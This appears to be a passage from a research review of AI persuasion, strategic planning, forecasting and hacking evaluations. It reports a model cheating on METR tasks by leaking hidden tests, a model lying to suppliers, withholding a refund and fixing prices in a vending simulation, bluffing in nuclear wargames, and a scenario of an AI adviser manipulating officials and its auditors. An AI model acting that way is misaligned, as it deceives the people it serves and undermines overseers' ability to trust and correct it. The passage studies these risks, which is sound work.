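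The last possibility would be worrying, because participants were bad at noticing false claims. The number of inaccurate claims a persuader made was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025) reported an earlier project that had already suggested facts were the best approach. The project tested 19 models on 76,977 British participants and 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the other person's moral values made it less persuasive than the simple instruction did.

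They also estimated how much a developer could gain in other ways:

- Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points.
- Personal information about the participant added about 0.4 points.
- Later training, after a model has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points.
- The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind, then had it choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o.

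The model in the last result is small enough to run on a laptop, so rules that cover only the largest models would not stop someone from building a persuasive model and misusing it.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When told to use facts, the newer version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. When the researchers combined the features that worked best, they estimated an effect of almost 16 points, and about 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. Lying doesn't seem to explain the persuasiveness, because telling one model to make up evidence increased its false claims but did not make it more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of trying to produce many facts.

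If volume is the explanation, it may also account for some of the early draws. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) told their chatbot to listen, show compassion and build rapport. It typically wrote fewer than 300 words in the whole conversation, about as many as the newer AI systems wrote in a single reply to participants in the study with debaters. It was roughly as persuasive as a campaign advertisement. Both teams also used older models, so volume is unlikely to be the only reason for their results.

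### From opinions to actions

Survey answers take little effort to give, and people often fail to act on them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore had AI models try to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the campaign. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second, which used a new set of persuasion strategies.

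The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that won the most signatures. Instructing the AI to provide information about the issue was among the most effective ways to change opinions but ranked last of eight for winning signatures. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, but they tested only 15 versions of the AI in one experiment and 8 in the other, so they could have missed a moderate one. The AI also increased signatures mainly among people who already supported the cause, whereas it changed opinions mainly among those who did not.

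This complicates the idea that AI persuades by supplying many facts, since that seems to explain its effect on opinions much better than its effect on actions. It also suggests that an AI system looking for human helpers, or a person using one to recruit them, might only need to find people who already sympathise and encourage them to act, rather than convert anyone.

In the fourth experiment of the contest with experts, participants spoke to a canvasser or to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes as before.

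Claude raised the average donation by 21.3p compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. That makes AI more than three times as effective, but this ratio is much less certain than the finding that AI did better, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. Claude persuaded more people to give something, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts from donors.

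Participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. The researchers also did not test a slowed-down Claude in this experiment, so it is unknown whether speed and volume mattered here as they did for opinions.

Typing may also have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since they normally speak to people on the doorstep or by phone. The paper cites some evidence that video makes political messages only slightly more persuasive, but it does not test canvassers in spoken conversations.

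### How long it lasts, and what it means for elections

The effects on opinion fade, but part of them can last at least a month. Chen and colleagues surveyed people again after five weeks and found that over half of their chatbot's effect on views about immigration remained, about the same proportion as for a video of a teacher making the case. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

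In the longest follow-up, from the contest with experts, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again in September 2026, five to ten months after the original conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but participants seem unlikely to have still been trying to please them after so long.

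How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on what the persuader wants. A voter has to stay persuaded until election day, but an engineer only has to be persuaded for the minute it takes to give away a password.

An election campaign could save its conversations for the final week, but the larger difficulty is getting voters to have them at all. Researchers pay their participants to talk, and most people are unlikely to spend 14 minutes discussing tax policy with a chatbot otherwise. Chen and colleagues estimated that, including the cost of reaching people, a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But they thought traditional methods were much easier to scale, and concluded that chatbots did not yet have substantially greater potential for mass persuasion. Their estimate relies on simulations and on models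 from 2024 and early 2025, so newer systems might do better.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied a real contest between candidates. A chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The change was in what people told researchers, and many other things influenced them before they voted.

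There is even less evidence from real campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters, including a company's own case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. These reports suggest that campaigns find the tools worth trying, but they are weak evidence about votes. None of the experiments described here measured how people voted. If both sides use similar tools, some of the effect will cancel out, though a side could still gain if it has better AI or a model that its developer allows to argue only certain positions.

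### Would people act against their own interests?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They meant particularly teams of humans, and especially teams with simple automated tools. The experiments are more relevant to some parts of this prediction than to others.

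AI outperformed trained human persuaders, both debaters and canvassers, by a meaningful margin. Its average effect on opinions was about 50% larger than the debaters'. But nobody tested AI against a team of persuaders working together in the same conversation, or against a human persuader assisted by AI.

The experiments also required very little sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised earlier tests in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, arguing that people often donate anyway. The objection applies even more strongly to a £1 bonus. Somebody who gives 50p to Save the Children may simply want to. Signing a petition for a cause you already support is even further from acting against your own interests.

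The literal prediction has not been disproved, mostly because nobody has tested it. The reasoning behind it, that trained people are already near the limit of persuasiveness and that speed rarely matters, now looks weaker. At least when it came to changing opinions, the debaters were well short of the limit, and most of AI's advantage over them seems to have come from speed.

They could reply, as they did to Scott Alexander, that they meant people who have AI to help them. A human persuader who could paste in AI-written text might well catch up. They also said it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as impatience. An allowance large enough to cover slow typing would remove AI's main advantage and leave very little that could prove them wrong.

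A better test would give people a real reason to refuse. Researchers could pay people a substantial sum to keep a password secret, or ask trained staff to follow a rule that protects others, then see whether AI persuaded them to give in more often than professional persuaders did. Such a test could only go so far, because no ethics committee would let researchers talk people into ruining their careers. Known incidents, such as one in which an AI agent pressured a software maintainer, cannot replace a controlled comparison.

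### How much persuasion would an AI system need?

The experiments provide no evidence that an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything. A 13-point average shift on a 100-point scale is large for one conversation, but many participants who began opposed were still opposed at the end. There is also reason to expect limits, because people have been trying to influence one another, and trying not to be fooled, throughout their evolutionary history, whereas mathematics and programming are recent.

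But an AI system might not need such extreme powers of persuasion. Dictators have won enormous power with merely human ones, although they needed the right circumstances and other people often constrained them. Writers who worry about slightly superhuman persuasion usually describe a less dramatic scenario, in which the system becomes a trusted adviser.

Suppose a minister uses an AI assistant every day for a year, and its advice is nearly always good. One day it suggests that a long-serving colleague has been undermining her. The claim is surprising, but so were some of its earlier suggestions that proved correct. She asks for the evidence against this, and the assistant gives her a weak version. Her staff seem to agree with the claim, but they have been using the same assistant. No single conversation has to be especially persuasive, because the assistant has a record of being right and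 controls what she reads.

Sceptics reply that ministers already receive slanted advice. Generals exaggerate military threats, officials defend their departments' budgets, and lobbyists leave out whatever does not suit them. Democracies have mostly coped, partly because advisers disagree and politicians learn to discount what they hear. A minister could consult a second AI system from another company, and rivals would have strong reason to expose a false claim. On this view, the real danger is people deferring to AI because it is competent, rather than being persuaded by it.

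The sceptics are right that the minister's mistake has more to do with trust than eloquence. The experiments provide little evidence about it because they tested strangers in single conversations. But the comparison with human advisers is weaker if a single AI model advises thousands of officials. A biased general misleads one government department, where colleagues know him and his history, while the same hidden bias in a widely used model would affect many offices at once, including those meant to check each other's work. A second AI system would help only if it did not share the flaw and people were willing to act when the two systems disagreed.

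An AI system could also approach many people instead of relying on one. If it had a 1% chance of persuading each of 200 employees to break a rule, and the chances were independent, it would have about an 87% chance of persuading at least one. A human fraudster could do the same, but would need far more time for the conversations. In practice the chances would not be independent, because the first employee to report a strange message would make the others more wary. So this approach works best where nobody realises that the messages are connected, or where people don't think they are worth reporting.

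Voters are protected partly because it is hard to get them to talk to AI at all, but this protects the people who build and supervise AI systems much less. An engineer at an AI company may exchange messages with a model all day and read long, fact-filled replies, which is close to the setting in which AI was most persuasive in the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a misaligned system could try to influence the people who audit it. Unlike the survey participants, these people can keep records of every conversation and take time over a decision. They can also require a second person to approve anything that would give the system more access, although this helps much less if that person asks the same model whether to agree.

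## How well do AI systems plan, forecast and outmanoeuvre opponents?

Strategy is the least directly measured of the four abilities. Researchers can measure persuasion by asking thousands of people for their opinions before and after a conversation, but they can't rerun a war to see whether another plan would have worked better. They can, however, measure three narrower skills that a strategist needs: finishing long tasks, predicting events, and beating opponents.

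AI systems are now very good at long tasks if a computer can check the result, and they forecast about as well as the best individual human forecasters. Their skill against opponents is much harder to judge, because most of the recent evidence comes from simulations in which AI systems play one another.

### Long tasks

The best-known measure of how well AI handles long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals, the group that tested GPT-4 for self-proliferation. METR calls it the "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

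1. METR assembles over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically.
2. For most of the tasks, it pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the rest.
3. It runs an AI agent on each task six times.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

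A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

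The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models, mostly as Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported them.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

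*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon, or the length of tasks AI can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon has since grown faster. METR published an update with much longer tasks in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

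The individual estimates are less precise than they look. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had little evidence of its limit. Lee reports that David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR first put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, and the higher figure in the table comes from a larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January.

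Increasing the time horizon by the same factor can also be harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it doesn't account for the jump from 3 hours to 12.

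Cheating has made recent models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the hidden tests METR used for marking. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR got three very different estimates, depending on how it scored these attempts:

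- 11.3 hours if they counted as failures, which is METR's usual rule (95% interval 5 to 40 hours).
- 71 hours if METR discarded them (13 to 11,400 hours).
- More than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

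METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring programming skill. But a system that finds an unguarded shortcut to its goal is using some of the strategic skill that worries people, so a low score might understate what it could do against a careless opponent.

### How reliability changes the picture

A plan with many steps needs each step to be very reliable. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and fails if any step fails. If the system gets each step right 99% of the time, the plan succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

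Time horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The figures for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart based on 50% success doesn't address reliable performance at all, which is his main objection to the panic over METR's graph.

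METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, but a simple model suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord gives a rough estimate. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about one-seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Real agents don't fit the model neatly. GPT-5's 80% horizon, for example, was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon.

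An agent can partly make up for this by checking its work. If it errs in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it is effectively 99.9% reliable per step. It can also try again. Five independent attempts at the plan with a 37% chance of success would have about a 90% chance of at least one success.

Trying again only helps if failure has few consequences. A criminal who uses AI to look for flaws in software can fail hundreds of times and keep going. An AI system trying to escape its developer's control might get only one attempt, because a failure would alert the people watching it. Marcus's point is therefore a good reason to doubt that today's systems could carry out a long, secret plan against people, but it is much less reassuring about misuse.

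### From carrying out a plan to choosing one

METR acknowledges that its tasks leave out much of what makes strategy difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways the tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every task, and no task involves cooperating or competing with another agent. Few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few punish a single mistake. Generals and party leaders usually face the opposite conditions. AI agents can work together, as hundreds of them did in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but METR's time horizon doesn't measure how well they do so.

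METR has started to test judgement as well. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

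In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. OpenAI said in November that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

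These success rates are much lower than a week-long horizon would suggest. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI staff may have given agents different work as the models improved, and if that work was harder, the success rate would understate the progress. But Naam's basic point seems right. A long time horizon is good evidence that a system can carry out a clearly specified plan, but much weaker evidence that it can tell which plan is worth carrying out.

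### Forecasting

A strategist has to predict the results of each plan to choose between them. Forecasting is easier to score than most kinds of judgement because people can eventually check a forecast against what happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will forecast meaningfully better than trained people, at least for geopolitical events such as elections. The reason they give in *AI as Normal Technology* is "irreducible error", the part of a forecast's error that comes from chance and that skill cannot remove.

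The usual way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who answers 70% will score 0.21 on average, and one who answers 80% will score 0.22. Most of the error is due to chance, so it would take more than 300 independent questions like this one to tell the two forecasters apart with confidence.

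ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, uses large numbers of questions for this reason. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 after adjusting for question difficulty, while the best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Based on the trend, the institute expected AI to match superforecasters around November 2026, though it thought the date could easily be a year earlier or later. If AI agents had already caught up by July, as *Tetlock Among the Machines* suggests, they did so slightly earlier than the institute expected.

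The Metaculus Cup that an AI system won in September supports the same conclusion. AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, which is harder to attribute to luck than a single win. The scoring probably helped them, because Metaculus gives credit for being right throughout the time a question is open, and an AI system can update every forecast every day, which few people with jobs can do.

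Some people claim much larger successes. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions a developer who said his system was beating the stock market by 25%, and the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander, who wrote the post, believes him but accepts that the stock market result could be luck. Such claims also suffer from selection bias, since people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

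None of this quite refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people but could accept that it would match them. Neither ForecastBench nor the Cup tested AI against a team of people with tools. Many ForecastBench questions are about things like share prices and economic statistics rather than geopolitics. Some of the AI entries can also see the current price on a prediction market, which already combines many people's views.

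Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is easier to test than their prediction. If the best human forecasters are close to the limit that chance sets on accuracy, AI should catch up with them and then improve very little. If AI keeps improving at a similar rate for another year or two, human forecasters were further from that limit than Narayanan and Kapoor believed. The results so far fit both possibilities, but they are harder to reconcile with the view that AI would stay behind the best forecasters.

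People may also disagree about what would count as meaningfully better forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor might make allowance for minor human limitations such as poor calibration, where events people call 80% likely don't happen 80% of the time. An AI system that beat people only because it was better calibrated might then not count as meaningfully better on their terms. It would still have an advantage if it used its forecasts to make decisions.

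The size of that advantage would depend on how many decisions the system makes. A small improvement in accuracy could be worth a fortune to a trader who makes thousands of bets, but it would do much less for a government deciding whether to start one war, because bad luck can outweigh a slightly better forecast.

### Opponents

#### Cicero

AI systems passed the best human players at chess and Go years ago, but the board game Diplomacy also requires players to talk to each other. Seven players compete for control of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private before each turn, then all move at the same time. Nobody can enforce a promise, so players have to work out whom to trust and when to break an alliance.

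In 2022 Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 games in an online Diplomacy league against 82 people. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. None of the other players' messages suggested that they realised they were playing an AI.

Cicero had two main parts. A planning program predicted what each player would do and chose Cicero's moves, and a fairly small language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Later research suggests that most of its success came from the planning. Wongkamjan and colleagues studied about two dozen further games in 2024 and found that Cicero's strategy was superhuman but people were still better at persuasion and deception.

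Cicero had the full rules and a large archive of human games to learn from. Each turn lasted only five minutes, which limited how much players could say. All the pieces were visible, so no player could hide an army. Cicero could only play Diplomacy, whereas newer language models can attempt almost any game that can be described in words.

#### Nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a strategy researcher at King's College London, put three AI models in charge of rival nuclear powers in a 2026 study called *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another or copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced what it intended to do, and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

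The models used the chance to bluff. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, which built its credibility, then went further than it had announced once the crisis became serious. GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost when the game had no fixed end, but it was much more aggressive and won most of its games when there was a known deadline.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to surrender or give the other side what it wanted. This is alarming if governments plan to take advice from such systems, but it is hard to interpret as evidence of strategic skill. The models played no human experts, so a win only means that one model beat another. Real leaders must worry about allies, voters and their own deaths, and they can't be sure an order will be obeyed. A model that treats the exercise as a game has little reason to avoid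 a nuclear strike that helps it win.

#### Running a business

In Vending-Bench, a business test by the company Andon Labs, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine for months. It finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In the first version, in early 2025, each agent started with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for a person who tried it once for five hours. But its results varied widely, and most models failed badly in some runs. One agent mistook the daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

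Newer models have been steadier. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 made about $8,000 in a simulated year in the second version of the test. This was a record at the time, but only about an eighth of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could make.

Opus 4.6 also did well partly because it promised a customer a refund it didn't pay, lied to suppliers about what their competitors charged, and agreed on prices with rival machines in a version where several agents competed. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to make money. The test therefore shows that the model could use these tactics, but is weaker evidence of whether it would use them without such encouragement.

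In the Vending-Bench simulation, other language models play the suppliers, and there are no real customers. When Anthropic and Andon Labs let an earlier Claude model run a small real shop in Anthropic's office in 2025, it lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Later that year, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded a newer version to give away most of its stock. Both experiments used models that are now old, but they suggest that a simulation can be misleading when it leaves out people who try to exploit the system.

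### Would these skills transfer to politics and war?

A program can become excellent at Go by playing millions of games against itself, because every game ends with a clear winner. Politics and war don't provide such clear feedback. A foreign minister might wait ten years to see the results of a decision, be unable to separate them from the effects of other events, and never learn how the alternative would have turned out. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics, is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes.

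Developers could train a system on simulated politics, but it would learn how the simulated opponents behave. If those opponents are language models that accept almost any plausible story, the system would learn to beat opponents who are easily fooled. Forecasting provides more realistic practice because forecasts are scored against real events. But forecasting contests provide ready-made questions with clear deadlines, while a strategist has to notice which questions matter and face opponents who may change their plans once they see what the strategist is doing.

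Human strategists have the same difficulties. A general fights very few wars, and political experts have a poor record of predicting events in their own field. This might make politics easier for AI than chess was in one respect, because the system would only have to beat opponents who have had little useful practice. It could also read far more than any staff of advisers and prepare for many more possibilities.

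Neither argument is conclusive. AI may progress more slowly in politics than in programming because politics provides limited feedback, but human weakness in this area means the barrier may not be high. A fair test would put AI systems against experienced officers or diplomats with their own tools, in long exercises where both sides can deceive each other and neither sees the whole situation. Even this test would be limited, because the players would know that no lives were at risk.

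Real conflicts are difficult partly because the other side keeps secrets. An AI system that could break into an opponent's computers could read their plans instead of having to guess them.

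## How good are AI systems at breaking into computer networks?

AI systems became much better at hacking during 2026. In April a model became the first to complete a simulated takeover of a small, weakly defended company network. By December two newer models could take over a much better defended network in every run they finished, typically for a few hundred dollars. Neither test had a security team trying to stop the attacker, so it is still unclear how these models would fare against competent defenders.

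### What an attack involves

An attacker first has to find a way in, such as a flaw in a program reachable from the internet or an employee who will give away a password. The first computer is rarely the valuable one, so the attacker explores the network, collects passwords and permissions, and moves from machine to machine towards the goal, which might be a secret file or control of the whole network. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) divides the process into seven stages, from scouting the target to taking control of it.

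A "vulnerability" is a security flaw in software, and an "exploit" is a working method of taking advantage of one. A "zero-day" is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists.

This work suits an AI agent well because it happens on computers, mostly through code and typed commands, which language models already handle. Success is usually easy to check, for example by seeing whether a password works. That gives an agent clear feedback during an attack, and it gives developers a training signal that politics and war don't provide. An agent can also try hundreds of ideas that fail on its own copy of a program without anyone noticing, though attempts on a live network may set off an alarm.

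### Tests on simulated networks

UK AISI has tested AI systems at hacking since 2023. Its simpler tests are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

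Each exercise tests only one skill, so UK AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out a whole attack. The first range a model solved, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (average of 16 steps out of 32) |
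| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The two results for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones come from two versions of the model, which UK AISI reported on about a month apart. UK AISI notes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a developer can make a model noticeably more capable without releasing a new one.

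Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens would probably have got further.

The Last Ones is easier than a real network in other ways. The agent starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders or defensive tools, and isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones.

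### A better-defended network

UK AISI then spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with automated protection on its computers, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a separate machine for its administrators.

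Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route deliberately planted for the attacker to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on security, reviewed Zero Energy's design and found no complete way through, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models completed the Zero Energy cyber range without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Given only a goal, the models reached it by forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, behaviour UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

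Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main reasons for caution:

- UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- Nobody, human or AI, was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A mistake in setting up a router let the models reach internal servers without first breaking into the outer ones, although they still had no passwords.
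- A Windows feature that helps protect passwords was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

The simulated network's lack of a security team probably matters most. A good team would have plenty of time to notice fifteen hours of experiments inside a network, though many organisations have no team monitoring theirs overnight. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade such a team. But he also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

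Neither range tested the models against human hackers, so their results are weak evidence on whether AI is superhuman at hacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware, graded by difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, which suggests that some attacks are still beyond AI. GPT-6 Astra is far better at hacking than a typical person, but these results don't establish that it outperforms the best experts, let alone a team of them with good tools.

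### How quickly the ability is growing

UK AISI also estimates a time horizon for hacking, much as METR does for software work. This is the time an expert needs for self-contained tasks that a model would complete 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. In May UK AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

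The estimates have some weaknesses. UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and had experts estimate the times for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure how long a task it could manage.

That was despite a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit on the ranges. UK AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare new models with old ones, but this makes all of them look weaker than they are. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate a horizon.

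The general trend looks more reliable than any single number. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5 months if any one model is left out, and METR's data on software tasks imply a similar rate. But these tasks don't include a defender either, so a longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean that an attacker could break into a proportionately better-defended company.

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

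On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking, the point at which its policy requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find zero-days of every level of severity and develop working exploits for them, in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
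- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes the level below Critical, "High", as covering models that can develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully help people carry out complex, stealthy intrusions. A model can therefore reach High by assisting people, but must work alone to reach Critical.

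OpenAI first tested whether Astra could write exploits for known flaws, and Astra got a perfect score. The company worried that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, during which it also found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws). In separate tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

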